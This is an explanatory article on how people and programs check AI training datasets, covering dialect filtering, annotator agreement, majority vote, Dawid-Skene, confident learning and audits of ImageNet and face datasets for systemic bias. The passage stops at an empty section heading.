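# Human quality checking of AI training datasets and systemic bias in curation

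## How training data is checked and what systemic bias means

Training data is the set of examples an AI model learns from. A large language model, which produces text, learns first from pretraining data, a very large collection that comes mostly from the web. Post-training then uses smaller sets of examples and ratings to shape how the model behaves. Curation means deciding which examples to include in these datasets, which to remove and how to label them. Annotators are the people who label or rate examples, and AI models now do some of that work too.

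Pretraining collections are too big for anyone to read. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a web collection that began with 252.6 billion documents and ended with 9.7 billion. A person who spent one second on each original document would need about 8,000 years. People therefore write rules and inspect samples, while programs make nearly all the individual decisions. A rule that misclassifies text in one dialect can then repeat that error throughout the collection. Such an error is a systemic bias, meaning that it consistently affects one group, dialect, region or viewpoint and does not average out.

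### One web page in the pipeline

The example below uses an imaginary page of match reports that a village football club in Bavaria publishes in Bavarian, a group of dialects that differ from Standard German in spelling and grammar. The steps and settings come from real pipelines, though developers vary the order.

The first decision, which pages to collect, depends on both people and a program. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its starting addresses came from a crowdsourcing effort in 2008, according to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. A crawler follows links outward from such addresses, so the club's page is included only if the crawler reaches it. People also compile blocklists of adult sites, and a program removes every page whose address is listed. Penedo, Kydlíček and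 colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, applied such a list before any other filter when they built a web dataset in more than 1,000 languages.

Next, a program guesses the language of the page and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. People choose the cut-off below which text is removed, or the formula that sets it. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a comparison of German datasets, reports a cut-off of 0.82 for German in FineWeb2, while *The German Commons* (2025) uses 0.65. If the club's page scores 0.7 for German, it passes theecond cut-off but not the first. A detector with a separate label for the dialect may still mistake it for German. *CHALIS* (2026) lists confusing a smaller language with a larger relative among the most frequent errors in web collections. The Olmo 3 pipeline would remove the page at this step regardless, because it keeps only English.

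Detectors also do worse on real web pages than on test sentences. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues asked native speakers to label the language of web text, then tested eight detectors on it. GlotLID, the detector that FineWeb2 uses, had an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. F1 combines the share of a detector's labels that are right with the share of each language's text that it finds. Newer methods help distinguish closely related languages. The method in *What Language is This?* (2026) raised F1 from 53 to 72 on a test of similar varieties.

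A program removes duplicates, using settings that people choose. It groups near-identical documents and keeps one from each group. The club's page has no copies, so it is kept, but the number of copies can still matter later. Penedo and colleagues repeat some documents up to ten times in the final dataset, depending on how well documents with the same number of copies fared in the filters. In most of the languages they checked, pages without copies fared badly, so those pages appear only once.

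The harm filter is a word list or classifier that removes text judged toxic, sexual or hateful. People write the list or label examples for the classifier, and a program applies the filter. An insult aimed at a referee may be enough to remove the page it appears on.

The work of quality filtering is divided in a similar way. One rule in FineWeb2 requires a page to contain at least two very common words of its language, from a list that a program builds by counting words in reference texts. Bavarian writers may put *i* for *ich* and *ned* for *nicht*, so fewer of their words are on the list, although a long football report would probably still contain two that are. Other quality filters are classifiers that learn from examples. For *Olmo 3*, developers took the good examples from question-and-answer and chatbot datasets, which look little like a report on village football. In some newer pipelines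 an AI model scores the text, and in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) its criteria include grammatical correctness. For *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), researchers inspected samples of an English collection and still found useful information in a fair number of documents with low scores for educational quality. In *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), developers deliberately keep some mid- and lower-quality text to preserve diversity.

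If the page is kept, it is then labeled. In pretraining, a program usually does the labeling. For example, the Olmo 3 pipeline sorts pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and another program chooses how much of each topic to use, within limits that people set. In post-training, people label more of the examples themselves, for instance by choosing the better of two answers.

People then spot-check the dataset by reviewing a random sample to judge the whole. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues read about 100 lines per language and removed three language categories whose few lines were plainly in the wrong language. However, a sample can only contain what is still in the dataset. The Somali collection in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) has 1,077,804 documents, and the detector found none in Maay Maay, a variety of Somali. Speakers may seldom write it online, earlier filters may have removed it, or the detector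 may have missed it. A reviewer could approve every sampled document without noticing the gap.

People make the final decision about releasing the data. Penedo and colleagues published their data before and after filtering so others could examine what the filters removed. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) describes a search of the discarded data for creole languages. Most of the recovered text was in the right language, or at least the right group of creoles.

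### How people and programs divide the work

In these steps, people write the rules and label a small set of examples, a program applies their judgement to the whole collection, and people check a sample of the result. *Olmo 3* illustrates the first two stages in its handling of private information. Annotators identified the kinds of PDF file that were unsuitable for the public. A conference paper names its writers and their employers on purpose, for example, but a bank statement that contains the same facts should never be used to train a model. One AI model then looked for personal information on the first page of every file, and another identified the type of document. Rules that combined the two results removed 4.9% of the files.

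The copying can go wrong when the program is used on text unlike its examples. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier trained on Twitter posts to search pretraining collections for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It took human review to reveal that the classifier was most often wrong where it was most confident. Three native speakers checked its finds in C4, a widely used web collection, and saw features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the false finds were lists of search terms and the names of musicians.

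In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Eight had checked a subset of labels by eye, but teams rarely document or publish these checks.

### Random error and systemic bias

In survey research, as *TED-On* (2019) sets out, error is the difference between the value obtained and the true value, and bias is the systematic part of it. Suppose that annotators rate the club's page for harmfulness from 0 to 10 and that the right answer is 2. Each rating equals 2, plus a bias *b* that all the annotators share, plus a random slip with standard deviation *s*. If *n* annotators rate independently, the expected squared error of their average is:

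b² + s²/n

If annotators share no bias and their errors are independent with standard deviation *s* = 2, one rating has an expected squared error of 4, and the average of a hundred ratings has an expected squared error of 0.04. If all the annotators mistake dialect for rudeness and rate the page 3 points too high, the figure for a hundred ratings is 9.04, because averaging reduces random error but not shared bias.

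Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split labelling error further into parts that come from the item, the annotator and the moment of labelling, such as when the annotator is tired. They tested the idea on 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Counting any departure from the consensus as an error, they found that errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74), less between annotators (0.30) and least between labelling rounds (0.22). Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error, but they measured ambiguity from the labels themselves, which creates part of that link.

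The pattern reversed when errors meant labels that the annotators themselves later rejected on review. Variation between annotators rose to 1.19, and variation between items almost disappeared. Four annotators are too few for precise figures, but the reversal shows that the apparent source of error depends on whose answer counts as right, which matters for anyone who wants to correct labels.

Disagreement in CommonLID was also uneven. Only 3.2% of the lines with more than one annotation had conflicting labels, and more than half of those conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) points out that for closely related varieties, the text alone often isn't enough to determine a single correct label.

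### Cohen's kappa

Teams usually judge labels by agreement, meaning how often annotators give the same label. The raw percentage flatters them when one label is very common, since two people who mark almost everything harmless will agree most of the time by accident. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share that two annotators would reach if each kept to their own overall proportions but assigned labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 pages:

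| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: harmless** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 pages, so pₒ = 0.90. Each calls 10% of pages harmful, so pₑ = (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 90%.

Suppose the five pages both annotators called harmful were harmless posts in a dialect that neither of them speaks. If both corrected this mistake, the top left cell would fall to 0 and the bottom right would rise to 90. Observed agreement would stay at 0.90, but chance agreement would rise to 0.905 and kappa would drop to about −0.05, because the shared mistake had produced all of the agreement beyond chance.

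Harvey and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators is evidence that a measurement can be repeated (reliability), not that it is correct (validity). Their interviewees knew this but still worked towards high agreement because outsiders expect it. Low agreement is just as easy to misread. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.747 on whether a text showed features of African American Language, but −0.021 on whether it promoted a stereotype. Deas and colleagues attribute the low agreement on stereotypes to differences of perspective.

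### Four places where bias enters

Survey researchers have long sorted errors by where they arise. *Big data, big problems* (2021) separates errors of representation from problems of validity, measurement and processing, and a similar division works for training data.

MIT's lecture notes *Dataset Creation and Curation* define selection bias as any systematic difference between the training data and the setting in which people will use the model. Web crawls have this bias from the start. Ziems and colleagues note that an active minority of users writes most of the web, and that this minority comes disproportionately from rich, educated, Western populations. Synthetic text has so far been a poor substitute for writing from underrepresented groups. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), a native speaker examined 100 items that an AI model had written in supposed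 Bavarian and classified 70% of the questions as Standard German.

**What the label measures.** One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team switched from labelling single sentences to labelling longer exchanges because this raised agreement, but a slur on a woman's character that came up three times in an exchange then counted only once. The labels therefore no longer reflected the effect of repetition on a listener. The wording and layout of a task also affect the labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which the share of "offensive" labels ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of the same labelling task.

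Crowdworkers, who label data online for small payments, are younger and better educated than the general population and have lower incomes, according to Eckman and colleagues. In one of their examples, a straight majority of annotators may rate anti-gay posts as safe. A majority vote would then record their shared mistake as the correct label.

**What filters discard.** Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.0009% in a collection with very strict filtering to 0.18% in one with little. These shares are rough because they come from the classifier that native speakers often contradicted. Filters may not be the main cause of the low shares. Most of the 16 were less likely to remove transcripts of natural speech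 than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports that the loss of non-standard text is associated with weaker model performance in those varieties, but this doesn't show how much the filters contribute.

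### Fair representation and equal error rates

Fair representation in a dataset does not guarantee equal error rates in the model trained on it. In its simplest form, fair representation means that each group's share of the examples matches its share of the population the model will serve. Equal error rates mean that the model is equally likely to be wrong for every group. For a harm detector, the false positive rate (the share of a group's harmless posts that the model flags) is often more informative than the overall error rate.

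Suppose that 2% of a population speaks a dialect and that a dataset of one million posts represents it exactly, with 20,000 posts in the dialect and 980,000 in the standard language. The MIT notes give a rule of thumb for how error falls as the number of examples *n* grows:

log(error) = −a · log(n) + b

If the same *a* and *b* hold for both groups, and each group's error depends only on its own examples, the dialect's error rate is 49ᵃ times the other group's, or about 3.2 times when *a* = 0.3. In practice, a model applies some of what it learns from one variety to another, which should narrow the gap. Proportional representation does nothing to close the gap.

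Equal numbers of examples from each group would not be enough to remove bias either, because the labels and content also matter. If annotators mark a fifth of harmless dialect posts as harmful, a model that reproduces their labels accurately will flag about a fifth of such posts, however many it is trained on. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged that 24.5% of the texts they reviewed from the filtered version of C4 reinforced stereotypes of African American Language or its speakers. Adding more such texts would increase the number of examples but also teach models those stereotypes.

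Eckman and colleagues explain that survey researchers and machine-learning developers use the word "representative" differently. A survey samples rare groups in proportion to their numbers, while a developer oversamples them so that the model has enough examples to learn from. Developers who want equal error rates across groups may have to give up proportional shares.

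## Crowd labels and agreement checks, from 2009

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers at Princeton introduced in 2009 for training and testing programs that recognise objects. By 2014 it held about 14 million images in 21,841 categories. That was too many for a laboratory to label by hand, so the team used web search engines to propose labels and crowdworkers to confirm them.

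### Search engines and voters

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The researchers entered each category's synonyms into several image search engines. They also added words from the parent category, so that "whippet" was also searched as "whippet dog", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average. Only about 10% of image search results were accurate, so people had to sort the candidates.

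Workers sorted the images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw a set of candidate images with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers judged each image independently, and the team kept an image only if a convincing majority had marked it.

Some categories needed more votes than others. At least ten workers voted on each image in an initial sample, and the team used these votes to calculate how likely an image was to be right after any combination of answers:

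| Votes so far | Cat | Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Workers then voted on each remaining image until its score reached a fixed threshold. Because the scores came from votes, 0.97 in effect measured how well two voters predicted a larger crowd's verdict, not how often an expert would agree.

The makers had good reasons to trust the result. An independent group checked images from 80 categories, drawn at random from different levels of the hierarchy, and found that 99.7% were correct on average. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, later found five errors in 1,500 test images from ImageNet-1k, a subset with 1,000 categories that researchers used in an annual competition. That is also 99.7% correct. The 95% confidence interval for the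 error rate runs from about 0.1% to 0.8%, so the sample was large enough for the purpose. The 99.7% figure measures precision, the share of accepted images that are correct, and doesn't count correct images that the voters rejected.

### Qualification tests and hidden questions

Other teams added controls on the annotators. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes the usual ones. In a qualification test, applicants label a few items before joining the project, and the organisers compare their answers with known answers or ask experts to judge them. An easy test reuses examples from the instructions to check whether applicants have read the instructions, while a harder one uses new items. Crowdsourcing platforms also let organisers admit only workers with a high acceptance rate on past tasks, but research that Klie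 and colleagues review found no clear relation between that rate and annotation quality.

Organisers test annotators during the work with hidden questions, which are items with known answers mixed in with the ordinary ones. They then retrain or remove annotators who get too many wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the ImageNet team used hidden questions when workers drew boxes around objects. One worker drew a box, another checked that it fitted, and a third checked that every object had one. The team mixed images with known answers into the checkers' tasks.

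A short test can separate careful annotators from guessers fairly well. If the test has 20 hidden questions with two possible answers each, and the pass mark is 14, an annotator who is right 80% of the time has a 91% chance of passing, while one who guesses at random has a 6% chance.

The test works only if its answer key is correct. If two of the 20 questions are harmless dialect posts that the key wrongly marks as harmful, an annotator who makes the same mistake is marked correct on both. With 80% accuracy on the other 18, this person passes 95% of the time. A speaker of the dialect who labels both posts correctly, and is equally accurate on the other 18, passes only 72% of the time. The test therefore removes some of the people best able to notice the error.

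### Majority vote

A majority vote gives each item the label that most annotators chose. Suppose that five annotators label posts as harmful or harmless, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

Nine such annotators would produce a correct majority 98% of the time.

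If all five annotators follow the same wrong convention on 10% of the posts, such as reading a friendly dialect word as an insult, and label the rest as before, the majority is right on 0.9 × 94.2%, or about 85%, of posts. Adding more annotators with the same convention can raise this figure, but not above 90%.

Agreement improves at the same time:

| | Independent mistakes only | Shared convention on 10% of posts |
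|---|---|---|
| Correct majority | 94% | 85% |
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 71% |
| All five agree | 33% | 40% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 25% |

Based on the last row, teams that keep only unanimous items in the hope of a cleaner dataset would discard many correct labels and keep every shared error.

Critics of ImageNet had concentrated on its categories for people and objects. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists to review all 13,450 images of wild animals in the ImageNet-1k validation set. The specialists judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. In the category for the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, 48 of the 50 images were mislabeled, and almost all of those showed domestic ferrets indoors. In the category for the kit fox, a separate species, 92% were mislabeled, partly because "kit" can also mean any young fox. ImageNet's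 original team had not consulted wildlife experts.

The voting task made such mistakes hard to catch. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that workers only confirmed or rejected the label that the search engine had proposed. They did not know what the other categories were, and few people can tell apart the 24 breeds of terrier among them. When Tsipras and colleagues showed annotators several possible labels for the same image, one at a time, the annotators often accepted labels that could not all be true. Many of ImageNet's labels therefore depended on which one the search engine had proposed.

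Luccioni and Rolnick also found that wrongly labelled birds were disproportionately species from the United States. The choice of categories was similarly skewed towards US birds. Of the 25 categories that name a single bird species, 60% cover a bird found in the United States, where only 8.4% of the world's bird species live.

Researchers still use ImageNet, and the errors persist. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which re-examined the weasel family with an expert's help, reports a high percentage of wrong labels for weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets in both the training and validation images.

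### Adjudication and Dawid-Skene

Adjudication turns several annotators' answers into one final label. Majority vote is the cheapest method. In manual adjudication, a skilled annotator or expert looks at the item and decides, which can correct a mistaken majority. To save time, some teams use software that accepts every item on which the annotators agree and sends only the others to the expert. In the example above, the expert would never see the posts with the shared mistake. Some disagreements also have no correct resolution because they reflect real differences of opinion.

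A majority vote also gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene proposed a remedy in 1979 for a medical problem: estimating patients' true responses from inconsistent records, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Their method estimates the labels and each annotator's reliability together:

1. Guess the label of every item, for example by majority vote.
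2. Treat these guesses as correct and count how often each annotator gave each answer to each kind of item. The result is a confusion matrix, a table of that annotator's typical mistakes.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For an item *i*, step 3 uses this formula:

P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × C₁(k, y₁) × C₂(k, y₂) × …

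Here π(k) is the overall frequency of label *k*, y₁ is annotator 1's answer, and C₁(k, y₁) is the probability that annotator 1 gives that answer when the true label is *k*. Suppose Anna is right 90% of the time, Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time, and the two labels are equally common. If Anna calls a post harmful and the others call it harmless, the score for "harmful" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the score for "harmless" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the post is harmful is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, so the method's result is "harmful" even though two of the three annotators answered "harmless".

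The tables can also record whether an annotator errs more in one direction. If one annotator often marks harmless posts as harmful but seldom does the reverse, the method gives that person's "harmful" labels less weight and "harmless" labels more. It can therefore correct for a few annotators' bias if the others do not share it.

It cannot do the same for a convention that nearly everyone follows. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the assumptions that annotators err independently and that each answer depends on the item only through its true label. Under these assumptions, annotators are no more likely to mislabel a harmless post in dialect than any other harmless post. If five annotators with an estimated accuracy of 80% all call it harmful, the odds in favour of "harmful" are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If a sixth annotator with the same estimated accuracy speaks the dialect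 and disagrees, the odds are still 256 to 1, and the next round counts that correct answer as a mistake.

The method also has practical limits. According to the MIT lecture notes, it needs a full table for every annotator, which is hard to estimate from few labels. With 1,000 categories, as in ImageNet-1k, each table has a million entries. If only one person has labelled an item, there is little to compare that label with.

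Researchers still use Dawid-Skene, now also on labels from AI models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes using it to combine two language models' classifications of comments in software code. Human labels for 400 comments supplied the starting estimates. Those labels provide some outside evidence of the models' reliability, but the calculation still treats the two models' errors as independent.

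### Spot checks and small groups

After labelling, a dataset may have to pass a spot check, sometimes with a pass mark set by a legal standard. If reviewers draw a random sample of 4,000 items and the pass mark is 96%, the dataset passes with up to 160 errors in the sample.

If a dialect makes up 1% of the data, it supplies about 40 of the 4,000 items. All 40 can be wrong, and the reviewers can still accept another 120 errors elsewhere. In general, for a group that makes up a share *g* of the data:

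overall error rate = g × group's error rate + (1 − g) × error rate of the rest

If the dialect makes up 1% of the items and all of those are wrong, along with 1% of the rest, the overall error rate is about 2%, and the dataset passes comfortably. A larger random sample would not change this result, because the dialect's share stays the same.

If reviewers sample by group, drawing 400 items from each of ten groups, they still read 4,000 items, but the dialect now supplies 400 of them instead of 40. With a pass mark of 96% for every group, the dialect fails at the seventeenth error. The larger sample also makes the estimate for the dialect more precise. If 20% of its labels are wrong, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 40 items and 4 points with 400. To report an overall error rate, reviewers must weight each group's result by its share of the dataset, because the sample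 no longer has the dataset's proportions.

Luccioni and Rolnick's review of wild animals found an error rate of 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, a difference that can't be seen in an average. Each category makes up only 0.1% of ImageNet-1k's test set, so the makers' sample of 1,500 pictures would have contained one or two labelled as black-footed ferrets.

However, small categories don't fully explain why the makers found so few errors in that sample. Wild animals account for about 27% of the images. If 12.3% of their labels were wrong, a random sample of 1,500 should have contained about 50 errors from wild animals alone, ten times as many as the makers found in total. The people who checked the sample most likely lacked the specialists' knowledge and accepted labels that the specialists would have rejected. Sampling by group would have included more ferrets, but the reviewers would still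 have needed the expertise to recognise them.

The method also requires knowing which group each item belongs to. For text, that often means relying on a program that identifies dialects, and such programs make errors. Very small groups may not appear in an ordinary sample at all. The lowest share of African American Language that Deas and colleagues measured in a web collection was 0.0009%. At that rate, about 96% of random samples of 4,000 documents would contain none.

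No sample of the finished dataset, however well designed, can measure what a filter removed. Imagine a million web pages, of which 10,000 are in a dialect. A filter wrongly discards 90% of the dialect pages and 10% of the others:

| | Pages in dialect | Other pages | Dialect share | Expected in a sample of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1,000 | 891,000 | 0.11% | 4 or 5 |
| Discarded | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8.3% | 333 |

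A sample of the kept pages can score 100% even if the filter wrongly discarded other pages. Reviewers could find those errors by sampling the discarded pages, provided the developers saved them.

### Confident learning

Checking random samples is an inefficient way to find individual errors when most labels are correct. Confident learning uses a program to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong, so that people can review those first. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang explain the method in *Confident Learning* (2019), and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) still ranks it among the most prominent of its kind.

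A classifier trains on one part of the dataset and predicts the labels of another part, and this repeats until every item has predictions from a version that did not train on it. The program then sets each category's threshold to the average probability that the classifier gives that category among items already labelled with it. For example, if images labelled "fox" receive an average fox probability of 0.7, the program counts an image labelled "dog" with a fox probability of 0.8 as a probable fox. When an image passes several thresholds, the program assigns it to the category with the highest probability.

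The counts form a table of given labels against probable true labels. The program uses this table to estimate how many errors of each kind the dataset contains. In a worked example from MIT's *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, it estimates that 10 of 100 images are foxes labelled as dogs, so it flags the 10 images labelled "dog" with the highest fox probabilities. Each category has its own threshold, so that a category on which the classifier is generally overconfident doesn't get too many of the flags.

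Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten well-known test sets. Errors in test sets matter because researchers use these sets to compare models. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item and chose between the given label, the program's suggestion, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported the given label. For the largest datasets, workers reviewed only a sample of the flagged items.

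| Dataset | Contents | Flagged | Reviewed | Confirmed | Estimated errors in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.1% |

Across the ten datasets, workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%. The true rate could be higher because nobody had yet checked the unflagged items. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images, they found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. They spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowdworkers' 5. Because the unflagged group was much larger, the estimated error rate for ImageNet rose from 6% to nearly 20%.

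That estimate uses a stricter definition than the makers did. In more than half of the unflagged problem cases (9.1 of the 16 percentage points), both the given label and the alternative were correct, for example because the picture contained two objects. The ImageNet voters only had to say whether the object was present, so they were right to accept these pictures. The remaining 6.9% is still many times the 0.3% that the makers reported.

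Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have a problem, so flagging made the experts' search more efficient. According to *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026), the success of such programs varies greatly with the dataset and the type of error.

### Why confident learning misses shared errors

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true category. A leopard can be more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub, but every leopard must have the same chance of being mislabelled as a jaguar. A bias against one dialect violates this assumption, because harmless posts in that dialect are more likely to be labelled "harmful" than other harmless posts. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) notes that errors that depend on the group are often the ones related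 to discrimination. *Data quality dimensions for fair AI* (2023) criticises Cleanlab, the software that implements confident learning, partly for making this assumption.

The classifier adds a more basic problem because it learns from the same labels it helps to check. Suppose annotators labelled 900 of 1,000 harmless posts in a dialect as harmful. A classifier that learns this pattern gives such posts a "harmful" probability of about 0.9. The 900 wrong labels match this prediction, so the program does not flag them. If the threshold for "harmful" is 0.85, it flags the 100 correct labels. Reviewers who share the annotators' convention would then change those labels to "harmful".

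The result is better when the bias affects fewer posts. If annotators labelled only 200 of the 1,000 posts harmful, the classifier would give the posts a "harmless" probability of about 0.8. The program would flag the 200 errors if the threshold for "harmless" were 0.8 or lower. But the threshold is an average over all posts labelled harmless, and it may well be higher if most of them are easy to classify.

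Results from the test sets suggest that image classifiers learn consistent label errors. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the ImageNet pictures for which reviewers had agreed on a different label. NASNet fell from first place by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of the reversal may come from how the pictures were chosen, because ResNet-50, a model related to ResNet-18, had flagged them and suggested the corrections. Correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged across the full validation set.

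*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) notes that wrong labels in the test data also make a fairness test unreliable. If the test labels contain the same errors about a group as the training labels, mistakes the model learned from those errors count as correct answers, and its error rate for the group looks lower than it is.

### How often researchers used the checks

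Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, mostly from 2018 or later. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the text. These papers reported the following checks:

| Check | Share of the 298 papers |
|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 52% |
| Separate step to validate the annotations | 41% |
| Pilot study | 22% |
| Qualification test | 18% |
| Training for annotators | 18% |
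| Estimated error rate | 18% |
| Questions with known answers | 9% |

Of the papers that needed to combine several annotators' answers, 34% reported using a majority vote, 14% reported using an expert's decision, and 46% did not clearly state their method. Only two papers used Dawid-Skene. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as poor in about 30% of the papers with human annotators because they reported no real check beyond combining labels.

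The figures count only what papers reported, so some teams may have done more. But the sample came from leading conferences and favoured popular datasets, so the overall picture is probably too optimistic. One researcher classified all the papers, with repeated checks but no second annotator. The survey did not cover comparisons of error rates between groups, so it cannot show how often anyone looked for that kind of systemic bias.

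Even agreement, the most common check, was often hard to interpret. About half of the reported agreement values came without comment, and some papers described values below 0.3 as reasonable. No paper gave a confidence interval for agreement. When teams estimated an error rate from a sample, the median sample size was 200 items and the median error rate was 6%. With 200 items, that rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Klie and colleagues recommend sampling at least 500 items.

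They use TACRED, a dataset for identifying relations between people, organisations and other things named in a text, to show the danger of small samples. Its makers inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later reviewed the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. But sample size can't explain a gap that large. If 23.9% of the labels had been wrong by the makers' own standard, a random sample of 300 would have contained about 72 errors, and they found about 20. As with ImageNet's animals, the later reviewers probably rejected labels that the original ones had accepted.

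## Audits of datasets that had passed their checks, 2018 to 2021

The usual checks test whether each label fits its item. In 2018, researchers also began auditing finished datasets and the models trained on them, by comparing results between groups of people or by questioning the categories. Four of these audits found systemic biases that could persist even when annotators agreed and records were accurate.

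### Missing groups in face datasets

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They first examined two collections of photographs that developers used to test such programs, including IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse. Of the 500 people in IJB-A, 79.6% had lighter skin, and 4.4%, or 22 people, were women with darker skin. A reviewer could have confirmed every label in the collection without noticing this imbalance.

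Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers combined into "lighter" and "darker". The last row of the table applies their error rates to IJB-A's mix of people:

| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of new test | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
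|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone, new test | | | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Everyone, with IJB-A's mix | | | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

With IJB-A's mix of groups, each program's overall error rate would fall by more than half, even though its performance on each group would be unchanged. Real results on IJB-A would differ because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting.

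Picture quality was another possible explanation for the gap in error rates, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else, so image quality doesn't fully explain the gap. The companies did not disclose their training data, so the audit could not prove that groups missing from that data caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may also correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in training.

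In a second audit, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which was new to the audit, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Publishing results by group was apparently enough to prompt improvements, but an outside audit can't show how much of the improvement came from new data.

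### ImageNet's person categories

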